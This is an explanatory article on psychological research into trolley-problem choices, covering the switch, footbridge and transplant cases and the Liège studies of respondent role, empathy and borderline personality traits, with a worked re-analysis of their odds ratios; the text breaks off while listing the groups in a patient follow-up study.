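# How perspective, borderline personality traits and empathy shape choices in trolley problems, and what this means for machine ethics

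## What do trolley problems ask, and how are the answers studied?

A sacrificial dilemma is a story in which harming one person would prevent greater harm to several others. The best-known kind is the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram is about to kill five people and someone can save them through an action that kills one other person. Philosophers invented these stories in the 1960s and 1970s to test moral principles. Psychologists began using them widely around 2000 and have since used them in hundreds of studies of how ordinary people weigh one life against several.

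Some of that research examines who gives which answer. Between 2021 and 2023, the psychologist Julian Nasello and his colleagues at the University of Liège in Belgium ran studies on whether answers are influenced by the respondent's role in the story, the respondent's empathy, and traits of borderline personality disorder, a psychiatric condition that involves unstable emotions and relationships.

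### The switch, the footbridge and the transplant

Foot (1967) introduced the runaway tram in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. Its driver can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. Foot thought the driver should clearly steer towards the one man, and she wanted to explain why sacrificing one person to save more seems monstrous in other cases. A judge could save five hostages from a mob by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Doctors could save several patients by killing one person for spare parts. Foot argued that our duty not to injure people is stronger than our duty to help them. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should injure as few people as he can, whereas the judge and the doctors would be injuring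 one person in order to help others.

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson challenged this answer in *The Trolley Problem* (1985) by changing who controls the trolley. In her version, the driver has fainted and a passer-by can throw a switch to turn the trolley onto a side track. If he throws it, he kills one person, whereas if he does nothing, he lets five people die but kills nobody. Foot's account implies that he should leave the switch alone, but Thomson was fairly sure that he may throw it. Experiments mostly use some version of this story, known as the switch case.

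The footbridge case goes back to Thomson's *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (1976). There is no side track. You are standing beside a very large man on a bridge over the line, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push him into its path, so that his body stops it and he dies. Thomson thought pushing him was very like a surgeon cutting up a healthy patient, and MIT OpenCourseWare's reading questions on her paper ask students to explain how the two are alike.

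That surgeon comes from the transplant case, which Thomson told most fully in 1985. Five patients will die today without new organs. Two need a lung each, two need a kidney each, and one needs a heart. A healthy young man whose blood type is right for all five comes in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks him for his organs, and he declines. Everyone Thomson asked said that the surgeon may not operate without the man's consent. *Moral Decision-Making in Trolley Problems and Variants* (Nasello, Dardenne and colleagues, 2023) used a version in which the healthy patient has come for a minor but urgent operation and the surgeon can make a lethal move during it.

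For philosophers, the "problem" is to explain why people judge such similar stories so differently. Guy Kahane of Oxford, commenting on Paul Conway's *What Do Moral Dilemmas Tell Us?*, points out that Foot and Thomson meant each case to be easy to judge on its own. The cases were thought experiments, and psychologists only later started treating them as dilemmas.

### How many people sacrifice the one

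The usual figures, about 90% approval for the switch and about 10% for the footbridge, come from a website that Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, ran from September 2003 to January 2004. Some 5,000 visitors answered the relevant stories. 89% said that a passenger named Denise may turn the train onto the side track, and 11% said that a man named Frank may shove a heavy stranger off the footbridge. The gap appeared in every group the researchers could test, by age, education, religion and nationality. Among those who accepted Denise's act, rejected Frank's and gave a usable explanation, 70% failed to name any factual difference between the two stories, although the researchers would have accepted almost any.

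Hauser and colleagues also wrote a pair of stories that differ in one respect. In both, a man throws a switch and one person dies. In one story, that person's body stops the train, and 56% of respondents found the act permissible. In the other, the death is a side effect, and 72% did. People therefore care whether the victim serves as a means, but this accounts for a gap of 16 percentage points, compared with 78 between Denise and Frank. The rest presumably comes from the shove itself, or from endangering a man who was previously safe.

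The 10% figure varies much more than its frequent repetition suggests. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from 70,000 people online. Averaged over countries, 81% chose the sacrifice in the switch case, 72% in a "loop" case and 51% in the footbridge case. In the loop case, the side track leads back to the main line and the one man's body stops the trolley. The order was the same in all 42 countries, but the percentages varied a good deal, and young college-educated men were overrepresented, at about a third of the sample. The order therefore looks reliable, while any particular percentage depends on who is answering and on the exact question. Nasello and colleagues also expected about 10% for the transplant case, a number they took from the footbridge case because they considered the two stories alike.

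### The dual-process model

Most later work starts from the psychological explanation that a push feels different from a switch because it provokes more emotion. *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (Greene et al., 2001) tested this idea. In each of two experiments, nine people lay in a brain scanner and responded to 60 short problems. Some were "personal", like the footbridge case, some were "impersonal", like the switch case, and some had nothing to do with morality, such as whether to take a bus or a train. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas that earlier work had linked to emotion. In the second experiment, people who approved of a personal harm also took longer to answer than people who rejected one, as though they had to overcome something first. The samples were very small by present standards, and Greene called the personal/impersonal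 distinction a "first cut".

The theory that grew out of this work is the dual-process model. As a chain of steps it runs roughly as follows:

1. The story proposes an act that would harm somebody.
2. If the harm is direct and physical, imagining it sets off a quick, automatic emotional reaction against the act.
3. This reaction pushes the respondent towards refusing.
4. Slower and more effortful reasoning compares the outcomes, five deaths against one, and pushes towards the sacrifice.
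5. The answer depends on which push is stronger.

In the switch case, the reaction in step 2 hardly happens, so most people decide by comparing outcomes and turn the trolley. In the footbridge case, the reaction is strong and most people refuse to push.

The model also predicts differences between people. Suppose two respondents reason equally well about outcomes, but one reacts more strongly to the thought of the victim's death. The push in step 3 is stronger for her and the push in step 4 is the same, so she should sacrifice the one person less often. A callous person, who has little reaction to overcome, should do so more often.

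This prediction assumes that respondents feel mainly for the one person who would be sacrificed. A respondent who feels just as keenly for the five others about to die has an emotional reason to make the sacrifice. In the model, emotion can favour the one because it is triggered by the act of harming him. The prediction becomes less secure when researchers replace this reaction to the act with a general tendency to share other people's feelings, as the Liège group did.

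*On the Wrong Track*, a philosophical critique, separates the model's claim that automatic processing produces judgements about rights and duties from its claim that controlled processing produces judgements about the greater good. Either claim could be true without the other. If empathic people did refuse the sacrifice more often, that would support the first claim but leave open whether people who accept the sacrifice have done any careful reasoning. How much of the model survives testing is still in dispute.

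### Judging an act and choosing it

Researchers end these stories with different questions. Hauser and colleagues asked whether the act was morally permissible. Greene asked whether it was "appropriate", and Awad and colleagues asked what a man in the picture should do. The Liège participants had to imagine being a character in the story and pick one of two options.

A moral judgement rates an act as right, wrong or acceptable, while a moral choice is a decision about which act one would carry out. In his doctoral thesis, *Les processus de prise de décision morale chez les personnes borderlines*, Nasello (2023) describes judging as an evaluation and deciding as the end of a deliberation in which that evaluation is only one factor. He gives two cases where the two differ. People with strong psychopathic traits can tell right from wrong but ignore it when they decide. Most people will also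 leave the switch alone if the lone worker on the side track is someone they love, even if they would normally think it right to save the five.

Nasello and colleagues cite the 90% and 10% as shares of people who "decided" to kill the one, although Hauser and colleagues had written that they were studying judgement, not behaviour. Someone may well think that Frank is permitted to push the man and still be unable to imagine doing it. Choosing an option on a questionnaire also differs from acting on a real bridge.

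### Why "group-oriented" and not "utilitarian"

Most of the literature calls the decision to sacrifice one person "utilitarian", after the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. It calls refusals "deontological", after theories on which some acts are wrong even when they would do more good. Conway grants that the labels have some basis, since philosophers who hold outcome-based theories endorse the sacrifice more often than other philosophers do. But he objects to inferring people's moral reasons from their answers, because someone can give the answer that utilitarianism supports without having a utilitarian reason for it. People with more psychopathic traits also tend to accept the sacrifice, and few people take this as evidence of concern for the general good. Kahane adds that utilitarianism usually requires people to give up a great deal of their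 own for distant strangers, and that a willingness to push somebody else off a bridge is poor evidence that a person would do this.

Nasello and colleagues use "group-oriented decision" for the option that favours the five over the one. The phrase describes the outcome, not the motive, which matters when the respondent has a stake in the story. For example, one of the five dying patients who votes for the surgeon to kill the sixth is making a group-oriented decision, but he is also saving himself. They also warn against assuming that the group-oriented option is the correct one.

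### Measuring empathy

Psychologists usually distinguish affective empathy, which is feeling what another person feels, from cognitive empathy, which is understanding what another person feels or thinks. A person can understand these feelings and thoughts without sharing them. Both of the main questionnaires rely on people's descriptions of themselves.

The Interpersonal Reactivity Index, developed by Davis (1980), has four scales of seven statements each. Two of them matter most for trolley research. Empathic concern is compassion for people in trouble, with items such as "I often have tender, concerned feelings for people less fortunate than me" (Eckerd College, *Interpersonal Reactivity Index*). Perspective-taking is the habit of imagining how things look to somebody else. This trait is separate from the perspective, or role, that an experimenter assigns to the respondent in a story. The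 other two scales measure personal distress, meaning one's own anxiety when others are suffering, and the tendency to identify with fictional characters. Researchers commonly treat empathic concern as the emotional side of empathy and perspective-taking as the cognitive side, as MedEdPORTAL's *Interpersonal Reactivity Index (IRI)* entry does.

The Liège studies used the Basic Empathy Scale. Jolliffe and Farrington (2006), in *Development and validation of the Basic Empathy Scale*, gave 40 statements to 363 fifteen-year-olds, cut the list to 20 and tested the shorter version on another 357. Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 5. Eleven statements measure affective empathy ("I get caught up in other people's feelings easily"), with scores from 11 to 55, and nine measure cognitive empathy, with scores from 9 to 45. Girls scored higher than boys on both parts. Women in the 2023 Liège study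 also scored higher on both, averaging 44.4 on affective empathy compared with 37.6 for men. An apparent effect of empathy may therefore partly be an effect of gender.

The emotional scales of the two questionnaires measure slightly different things. Several items on the Basic Empathy Scale are about catching other people's feelings. UC San Diego's *Basic Empathy Scale* page lists one about becoming scared around frightened friends. Empathic concern, measured by the other questionnaire, is closer to kindness. A person can score high on one and middling on the other, so a result for "affective empathy" may depend on which questionnaire the researchers used.

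### Measuring borderline traits

Borderline traits are impulsivity and unstable emotions, relationships and self-image. Everyone has them to some degree. When they are severe and lasting, a clinician may diagnose borderline personality disorder, which affects an estimated 1% to 3% of people at some point in their lives.

Nasello and colleagues measured borderline traits with the short form of the Five-Factor Borderline Inventory. Respondents rate 48 statements, such as "My emotions can get out of control", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), so totals can range from 48 to 240. The 427 participants, who were supposed to have no psychiatric history, averaged 110, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 27.7. The researchers treat a total of 162 or more as a sign of marked borderline traits. That is nearly two standard deviations above the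 average, so the study mostly compares people with few borderline traits and people with a moderate number.

The dual-process model gives a reason to expect these traits to matter. A review of earlier studies had found higher affective empathy in borderline patients than in healthy people, and callous people, at the other end of the emotional scale, were known to sacrifice the one person more often. The Liège group therefore predicted that people with more borderline traits would make fewer group-oriented decisions.

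### Reading a correlation and an odds ratio

A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to +1. If affective empathy correlated at −0.20 with how acceptable people find the footbridge push, people one standard deviation above average in empathy would, on average, rate the push 0.2 standard deviations below the mean. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two quantities have in common, here 4%. In a large sample, even a very small correlation can be statistically significant, which means only that chance alone would rarely produce it. Hauser and colleagues found a clearly significant correlation of 0.118 between age and judging their two matched switch stories differently, but age accounted for only 1.4% of the variation.

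A correlation also doesn't show what causes what. Experimenters can randomly assign people's roles in a story to see how the roles affect their choices, which they can't do with personality.

When the outcome is a yes-or-no choice, researchers often report an odds ratio instead. The odds of a choice are the share of people who make it divided by the share who do not. If 10 people in 100 sacrifice the one person, the odds are 10 to 90, or about 0.11. An odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds to about 0.22, which corresponds to about 18 people in 100 rather than 20. Starting from 50 people in 100, the same odds ratio leads to about 67. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means the choice becomes less common.

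For questionnaires, the odds ratio usually describes the effect of a single point on the scale, so it can look negligible. For example, an odds ratio of 1.01 per point on the borderline inventory compounds to about 1.32 over one standard deviation of 27.7 points (1.01 to the power of 27.7). If 10% of people with an average score would sacrifice the one person, about 13% of people scoring one standard deviation higher would do so.

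## Does it matter which person in the story you are?

In most trolley research, respondents imagine being someone who decides about other people's lives at no risk to their own, such as the person at the switch, the person on the footbridge or the surgeon. The Liège group tested what changes when respondents imagine being one of the people who stand to lose something.

### The tram driver and the late student

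Nasello, Dardenne and colleagues (2021), in *Does empathy predict decision-making in everyday Trolley-like Problems?*, began with a trolley problem in which nobody dies. A tram is taking students to their university, a nonstop journey of an hour and a half. Halfway along the line, a student who missed the departure for a good reason is waiting on a platform. If the tram stops, it will arrive about 15 minutes late, and some of the students on board will probably be late for class. The university is strict, and students who are late may lose their place in the first round of final exams. If the tram doesn't stop, only the student on the platform runs that risk.

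The 255 participants were all students at Liège, and about three quarters were women. Each answered in random order as the tram driver and as the late student, whom the tram company allows to decide whether the tram stops. In both roles, the group-oriented decision is to keep going. As the driver, 74.5% chose it, but as the late student only 54% did, which is not reliably different from an even split. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of stopping the tram were 2.6 times higher for the late student than for the driver. As the late student, 58% of women and 42% of men let the tram go by.

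Participants who stopped the tram could add a penalty for the late student, such as an extra fare. Of all participants, 6% did so as the driver and 18% as the late student, partly because more people stopped the tram as the student. Among those who stopped it, about 21% added a penalty as the driver and 38% as the late student, so people seem more willing to add a penalty when they stop the tram for their own benefit. The researchers suspect guilt is the reason, but they did not measure it.

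Self-interest probably explains most of the drop from 74.5% to 54%, but the two roles also differ in their duties, since a driver has a timetable to keep and a tram full of passengers in his care. In his thesis, Nasello treats the shift between roles as the study's main result and calls the effect of affective empathy particularly weak.

### Three roles in two stories

Nobody in the tram study played a passenger. In the 2023 study, Nasello and colleagues added the passenger as one of the five roles and used two new stories set during the Covid-19 pandemic. They recruited 427 participants aged 18 to 38 through social media. Of these, 54% were women, and most had a university degree.

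One story is the transplant case, in which the respondent plays the surgeon, the new patient or one of the five dying patients. In the other, a small company has to cut jobs and its six employees have gone on strike. The boss calls their spokesperson to a private meeting. Either the spokesperson gets a guaranteed job and the other five leave without severance pay, or the spokesperson leaves without severance pay and the other five get guaranteed jobs. The respondent plays the boss, the spokesperson or one of the five, and always decides alone. The other characters cannot find out who decided.

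The researchers tested four everyday dilemmas on 24 people and chose the layoff story, which participants found realistic, upsetting and not at all amusing. Their reaction matters because critics complain that trolley problems often entertain respondents more than they trouble them.

The shares of group-oriented decisions in the two Liège studies were as follows.

| Respondent's role | Late student (2021) | Layoff (2023) | Transplant (2023) |
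|---|---|---|---|
| Outside decision-maker | 74.5% (driver) | 92% (boss) | 9% (surgeon) |
| The one | 54% (late student) | 54% (spokesperson) | 13% (new patient) |
| One of the five | no such role | 94% | 18% |

The story matters more than the role. A boss and a surgeon are both outsiders weighing one person against five, yet answers to their stories differ by 83 percentage points. The boss's story is about jobs, which matter less than lives, but the two stories also differ in structure. The boss, like Foot's tram driver, has to harm somebody whichever option he picks, whereas the surgeon can operate properly on the new patient and harm nobody.

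In the layoff story, people's choices depend heavily on their role. Almost everyone in the role of the boss or one of the five employees would lay off the spokesperson, but 46% of those in the spokesperson's role would keep their own job at the expense of five colleagues. Bosses and employees give practically the same answers. Being one of the five may still have an effect, but 92% of bosses already chose the group, which left hardly any room for an increase.

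The paper doesn't make entirely clear whether each participant played one role per story or all three, but the gender comparisons show that they played all three. For the surgeon, the researchers report a chi-square statistic of 7.45 and an effect size of 0.132. Dividing the chi-square by the square of the effect size gives about 428 people, so everyone played the surgeon. The same calculation for one of the five dying patients gives the same number. Participants could therefore see that only their role was changing. Some may have tried to stay consistent, which would shrink the differences between roles, and others may have answered as they thought a person in each role would. Randomizing the order balances out which role came first, but it doesn't stop people from comparing roles. Analyzing only each participant's first answer would be a useful check.

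### Working out the odds by hand

The published odds ratio for the boss compared with the spokesperson is 11.3, which we can roughly check using the percentages. Among bosses, 92% made the group-oriented decision and 8% did not, so their odds are 92/8, or 11.5. The spokesperson's odds are 54/46, or 1.17. Dividing 11.5 by 1.17 gives an odds ratio of about 9.8.

Rounding in the percentages could raise the odds ratio of 9.8 to about 10.7 at most. The rest of the gap arises because the percentages average over people who differ in how readily they favour the group, which pulls the odds ratio towards 1. The model instead estimates how the odds change when the same person moves from one role to the other.

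A standard approximation converts the model's odds ratio into one comparable with the percentages by dividing its logarithm by √(1 + 0.35σ²), where σ² is the variance between participants. For the layoff story, the model's fit statistics imply a σ² of about 0.34, which lowers the published odds ratio from 11.3 to 9.9, in agreement with the percentages.

### A probable labelling error

The same check fails for the transplant story. According to the labels in the published table, the new patient is again the baseline, with an odds ratio of 3.15 for one of the five and 1.67 for the surgeon. The surgeon's ratio would mean that surgeons made the group-oriented decision more often than new patients. But 9% of surgeons made it, compared with 13% of new patients, so the ratio should be below 1.

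The numbers make sense if the baseline is actually the surgeon. The odds are then 0.10 for the surgeon (9/91), 0.15 for the new patient (13/87) and 0.22 for one of the five (18/82). Participants differed from each other much more in this story (σ² of about 3.9), so converting the model's figures to averages over people changes them more.

| Published odds ratio | Translated into an average over people | By hand, with the new patient as baseline | By hand, with the surgeon as baseline |
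|---|---|---|---|
| 3.15 | 2.1 | 1.5 (one of the five) | 2.2 (one of the five) |
| 1.67 | 1.4 | 0.7 (surgeon) | 1.5 (new patient) |

The figures in the last column, unlike those in the third, are close to the translated ones. The significance tests are consistent with this. In the researchers' simpler comparisons, the difference between one of the five and the surgeon is very unlikely to be chance (p < .001), while the difference between one of the five and the new patient is borderline (p = .037). The model's larger odds ratio has p < .001.

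Most likely, the transplant model used a different baseline from the layoff model, but someone carried over the layoff model's labels. This is an inference from the arithmetic. Rerunning the model on the researchers' raw data, which are public on the Open Science Framework, would settle it.

If the inference is right, the main finding still holds, because the role still affects the answers. But Nasello and colleagues write that moving from the new patient to one of the five multiplies the probability of a group-oriented decision by 3.2, which needs correcting. The figure concerns odds, not probability, and would describe the move from the surgeon to one of the five. The odds ratio between the new patient and one of the five, calculated by hand, is only about 1.5.

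### Why would 13% give up their own lives?

The researchers had expected respondents to make the fewest group-oriented decisions when they imagined being the new patient, since they would be choosing to die. Instead, 13% (about 56 people) made that choice.

Nasello and colleagues suggest that these respondents saw the operation as closer to assisted suicide than to murder. This seems right, because the objection in Thomson's version was that the young man had not consented, and a respondent who plays the patient and chooses the operation does consent. The change of role removes the main objection to the killing but adds a very strong personal reason against it, and the two may roughly cancel out. The difference between 13% and the surgeon's 9% could easily be chance (p = .12), so we mainly need to explain why the share did not fall.

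The gender results offer some support. In the role of the surgeon, 13% of men and 6% of women made the group-oriented decision. In the role of one of the five, 24% of men and 13% of women did. Men and women did not clearly differ in the role of the new patient. This pattern fits the researchers' belief that women are more reluctant to harm somebody else, because the new patient harms only himself.

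The researchers also noticed that most of the 56 were young students, with a median age of 22, and wondered whether unusual altruism or a wish to look good had influenced their answers. They considered suicidal thoughts unlikely, because participants had reported no psychiatric history and those who sacrificed themselves had ordinary scores for borderline traits. Choosing self-sacrifice on a questionnaire also carries no risk, so 13% is probably an upper limit on how many would do it in real life.

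### What "one of the five" mixes together

A dying patient who chooses the lethal operation on the newcomer saves himself and four other people. He may want to live, feel loyal to the others on the ward, or think that five lives outweigh one. Because all of these motives lead to the same choice, Nasello and colleagues call it a mixed decision. The surgeon would have to kill the newcomer himself, whereas a patient who chooses the operation presumably leaves the killing to the surgeon. The rise from 9% to 18% could come partly from the patient's distance from the killing.

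Researchers could separate these motives by adding versions of the story. In one, the operation would save only the respondent, so it would no longer save more people than it killed. In another, the respondent would be on the ward with the five but would recover anyway, so a respondent who still sacrificed the newcomer would not be doing it to survive.

Even so, self-interest had limits in the transplant case, where 82% of respondents refused the operation when their own imagined life depended on it. Suppose all six patients voted, each as the average respondent in that role did. The sacrifice would get (13 + 5 × 18)/6, or about 17% of the votes. If everyone voted purely to save himself, it would get five votes out of six, or 83%. Averaging the six employees' answers in the same way gives 87%, slightly more than self-interest alone would produce. Since most respondents refuse the operation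 even as one of the five, people who refuse to kill the new patient aren't just forgetting what the other five would want.

In 2008, Moore and colleagues put the decision-maker in the threatened group in some of their 24 dilemmas, so Nasello and colleagues overstate when they write that earlier trolley research had tested only the outside decision-maker. *The Role of Self-Sacrifice in Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva, Iliev and colleagues, 2015) reports that respondents approved more of killing one person when this would also save themselves. The Liège result for the dying patients agrees with this finding. It also shares a weakness that Sachdeva's group had pointed out, since a person in the threatened group may be favouring himself or the group.

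### Giving up your own life instead of someone else's

In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson considered a bystander who can turn the trolley onto a workman, turn it onto himself, or let it kill five people. She argued that he may not sacrifice the workman when he could sacrifice himself. She then reconsidered the ordinary switch case, where the bystander cannot sacrifice himself. She argued that most people would not die for five strangers and are not morally required to, so the bystander has no reason to assume that the workman would agree to die. She concluded that the bystander must let the five die, reversing her 1985 view.

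Huebner and Hauser gave respondents a three-track case of this kind in 2011. Sachdeva and colleagues report that 48% turned the trolley onto the other person and 33% turned it onto themselves, which leaves about 19% who did nothing. Nearly half chose what Thomson thinks is forbidden. The 33% is much higher than the 13% in the transplant story, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. A new patient who does not want to die has to let the five die, while a bystander with three tracks can save the five and himself by killing somebody else. Respondents who turned the trolley onto themselves had rejected that option. Sachdeva and colleagues add that three options shown together can influence each other, so the exact percentages may not be very stable.

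Some of Huebner and Hauser's respondents also offered, unprompted, to jump off the footbridge themselves. Huebner and Hauser dismissed these answers as absurd responses to an absurd story. Sachdeva and colleagues took them seriously and ran three experiments.

In the first, 122 students in India and the United States rated their approval of sacrificing themselves or someone else on a scale from 1 to 6. In switch-type cases, they approved about equally of sacrificing themselves (3.87) and another person (3.98). In footbridge-type cases, they approved more of sacrificing themselves (3.78) than another person (3.31). The usual gap between the two kinds of case therefore almost disappeared when participants considered sacrificing themselves. People seem to object to using somebody else's body on the footbridge, but object less to using their own. However, the effect was small, and the sample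 was mostly male students from one Indian university.

Suffering a heavy personal loss doesn't earn approval if somebody else has to die for it. The second experiment, with 422 students, most of them in Iran, tested whether people just admire whoever suffers such a loss. It added close relatives as victims, since losing a child or a parent is terrible for the person who decides. On a scale from −3 to 3, respondents rated self-sacrifice 0.82 on average, sacrificing a stranger −0.14 and sacrificing a relative −0.67.

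These ratings are moral judgements, while the Liège participants made choices. Many people would admire someone who jumped in front of a trolley to save five strangers but would not jump themselves.

### Not knowing who you will be

Respondents in the Liège studies always knew which person they were. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) instead had participants ask themselves what they would want if they might turn out to be any of the people affected. This method comes from political philosophy, where the "veil of ignorance" means choosing rules without knowing what position you will have under them.

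If you have an equal chance of being any of the six people in a dilemma that sets five lives against one, sacrificing the one gives you a 5 in 6 chance of surviving, and refusing gives you 1 in 6. Even a completely selfish person should prefer the sacrifice. Participants who did this exercise then answered an ordinary version of the same dilemma, and they made more group-oriented decisions than those who had not done the exercise. The result held across seven experiments with 6,261 people. These experiments included a medical dilemma, a real donation to charity and a policy question about self-driving cars. The researchers ruled out ordinary perspective-taking as the explanation.

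Behind the veil of ignorance, you could turn out to be anyone in the story, so self-interest leads you to weigh everyone's interests equally. In a fixed role, you have only one person's interests to protect. This explains why imagining yourself in someone else's place can have opposite effects. The spokesperson who thinks about his own job favours the group less, while a participant who thinks about all six positions favours it more. Philosophers may still doubt whether the veil is the right test for these cases, because a gamble that everyone would accept in advance is not the same as consent from the man on the operating table.

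### Changing only the viewpoint

*Moral Hypocrisy on the Basis of Construal Level* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2015) varied how close respondents were to the decision without putting the decision-maker's own life at risk. The participants were 768 male students in China, who each considered either the switch or the footbridge case. About half decided as the person in the story, and the others advised a Mr Zhang, who was in the same situation. They answered on a scale from 1 (do nothing) to 6 (act).

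In the switch case, deciders and advisers gave nearly the same answers when five lives were at stake, 4.80 and 4.91. On the footbridge, deciders were more willing to push than advisers, 2.62 to 2.09. With fifteen lives at stake, both groups were more willing to push and the gap widened to 3.74 against 2.80, although the widening could be due to chance. All of these differences are small compared with the difference between the switch and footbridge cases.

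Xiao and colleagues call the gap moral hypocrisy, but one group of men decided and another advised, so the study didn't show anyone applying a stricter standard to Mr Zhang than to himself. The result also doesn't fit well with construal level theory, on which the study was based. According to the theory, people think more abstractly about distant events and pay more attention to outcomes than to how they come about. Advisers should then care more about the number of lives and less about the push, but the opposite happened. Perhaps people are careful about recommending a killing that someone else would have to carry out and answer for.

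People who judge a killing afterwards are even more distant from it. For *When the killing has been done* (Behnke, Strobel and Armbruster, 2020), 1,004 German-speaking adults, mostly students and graduates, read about people who had killed for personal gain or to save others. They rated how appropriate each killing was, how they felt about the killer and how severe the punishment should be. Since everyone read the stories as an observer, the study can't show whether observers are stricter than people who have to decide. Behnke and colleagues note that some earlier studies found a difference between the two positions and others did not. The choice of stories may explain some of this disagreement if viewpoint matters on the footbridge but not at the switch, as it did for the Chinese students.

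People can also picture the same scene from different viewpoints. In *The perspective-simulating mind* (preprint January 2026, journal version May 2026), Ernst, Kronbichler and Meyer asked 156 people online about either the switch or the footbridge. After each answer, participants said whether they had pictured the scene through their own eyes or from outside, as if watching a film. In the footbridge case, those who pictured it from outside found the push more acceptable. In the switch case, the imagined viewpoint made no difference to acceptability, and it didn't clearly affect what people said they would do in either case.

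The footbridge results in *The Perspective-Simulating Mind* rest on little data. Figures in its supplement imply that, of the 82 people who read the story, only 16 found the push acceptable and just 3 would have pushed. With so few, the study could hardly have detected an effect on willingness to push. The question people were asked also influenced their imagery. About 56% pictured the footbridge through their own eyes when they judged the act, and 68% when they considered doing it. Because participants reported their imagery after answering, Ernst and colleagues leave open whether the imagery shaped the judgement or the reverse.

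The third experiment by Sachdeva and colleagues avoids this last problem because the researchers assigned the viewpoint. Their 186 online participants saw a drawing and read a description of the footbridge, either from the actor's position or from outside, and the actor either jumped or pushed someone else. It is the only study here that varies both who dies and the respondent's viewpoint. Participants who took the actor's position approved more of jumping (4.44) than of pushing (3.47). Those who viewed the scene from outside showed no reliable difference.

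Distance from the act had no consistent effect in the footbridge findings. The Chinese advisers were further from the act than the deciders and less willing to recommend it, but people who pictured the scene from outside were more accepting of it. Responsibility may matter more than distance, since an adviser still has to tell somebody what to do, unlike a person watching an imagined film.

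## Do people with borderline traits choose differently?

Nasello and colleagues expected people with more borderline traits to make fewer group-oriented decisions, partly because of their higher affective empathy. This would be the opposite of the pattern in callous people, who can also be impulsive but react much less emotionally.

The paper *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) in which even psychopathic traits, such as callousness, had only a small relationship with unusual moral judgements.

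The empathy argument also requires that people with more borderline traits share other people's feelings more, and that people who share feelings more refuse the sacrifice more often. The effect gets weaker at each step. Suppose borderline traits correlate with affective empathy at 0.25, and affective empathy correlates with group-oriented decisions at −0.20. If empathy is the only connection between traits and decisions, they should correlate at 0.25 × −0.20, or −0.05. Reliably detecting a correlation that small takes about 3,000 people.

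Nasello and colleagues' second reason allows for a larger effect. Under the dual-process model, anyone who reacts strongly to the thought of killing should refuse to kill more often, whether or not the reaction comes from empathy.

They also speculated that borderline traits would matter more when respondents had a personal stake. It's hard to see how this follows from the model. The emotional reaction in the model is against harming somebody else, and a spokesperson who gives up his own job harms nobody else. If he feels strongly for his five colleagues, he has an emotional reason to favour the group.

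### Opposite results in the two stories

In the 2023 study, people with more borderline traits were slightly less willing to lay off the spokesperson, as predicted, but slightly more willing to kill the new patient, contrary to the prediction. Each additional point on the borderline inventory multiplied the odds of a group-oriented decision by 0.992 in the layoff story and by 1.013 in the transplant story.

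Over one standard deviation of 27.7 points, these odds ratios become:

- layoff: 0.992 to the power of 27.7, or about 0.80
- transplant: 1.013 to the power of 27.7, or about 1.43

The published 95% confidence intervals, converted in the same way, run from about 0.66 to 0.95 for the layoff story and from about 1.03 to 1.73 for the transplant story. Neither includes 1, so both results count as statistically significant (p = .009 and p = .022). But the researchers tested three traits in each of two stories, and each of those six tests could have produced a false positive. A common, strict correction divides the usual threshold of .05 by six, giving .0083. Both results miss that threshold, though the layoff result only narrowly.

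Both models also included affective and cognitive empathy, so the borderline coefficient reflects differences in borderline traits between people with the same empathy scores. The models therefore don't fully test the hypothesis that borderline traits reduce sacrifices partly because they come with more empathy, since holding empathy constant removes that part of the effect. In the layoff story, affective empathy and borderline traits were also associated with choices in opposite directions, although the researchers had expected them to work the same way.

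The inventory combines twelve areas, including fragility, unstable emotions, anger, distrust, rashness and manipulativeness. Manipulativeness is also a psychopathic trait, and the hypothesis would predict that it leads to more sacrifices, not fewer. Nasello and colleagues analysed only the total score, so a tendency to refuse sacrifices linked to one area could cancel out a tendency to accept them linked to another.

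### Do the effects belong to particular roles?

Based on plots of the predicted choices, Nasello and colleagues report that the layoff effect occurs in the role of the spokesperson and the transplant effect in the role of one of the five dying patients. But the model in their table of coefficients has no interaction terms to let the effect of borderline traits differ between roles. It estimates one odds ratio for these traits in each story and applies it to all three roles.

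Even with a single odds ratio, lines on a plot of probabilities differ in steepness, because the same change in odds shifts a share near 50% more than one near 0% or 100%. The table below applies each story's odds ratio to the shares in that study, after converting the ratio to an average over people, as for the role effects. This conversion changes 0.80 to 0.81 and 1.43 to about 1.26.

| Respondent's role | Layoff: average traits | Layoff: one standard deviation higher | Transplant: average traits | Transplant: one standard deviation higher |
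|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside decision-maker | 92% | 90% | 9% | 11% |
| The one | 54% | 49% | 13% | 16% |
| One of the five | 94% | 93% | 18% | 22% |

In each story, the largest change is in the role that Nasello and colleagues single out. Their plots could therefore look this way even if borderline traits had the same effect in every role.

According to a footnote, borderline traits did not significantly predict the new patient's choices, so the researchers may also have analysed some roles separately. But a significant result in one role and a non-significant result in another don't show that the effect of borderline traits differs between them. The raw data are public, so anyone could test this by adding the missing interaction between borderline traits and role to the model.

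One sentence in the paper's discussion also reverses the layoff result. According to that sentence, group-oriented decisions increased with borderline traits among spokespersons, but the coefficient, the results section and the rest of the discussion all show a decrease. The sentence appears to be a mistake.

### Fifteen patients and an unexpected third group

For his thesis, Nasello and the psychiatrist Jean-Marc Triffaux ran a follow-up with 15 women diagnosed with borderline personality disorder, whom they recruited through psychiatrists in the Liège area. A diagnosis requires at least five of nine criteria, and in a structured interview these women met a median of eight.

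The researchers planned to compare the patients with healthy women of similar age, education and income. About half of the healthy recruits turned out to have above-average borderline traits, so the researchers divided them at 125 points on the inventory, a cut-off they call arbitrary. This produced three groups:

- 15 patients, averaging 178 points
- 13 controls with high traits, averaging 147
- 15 controls with low traits, averaging 94

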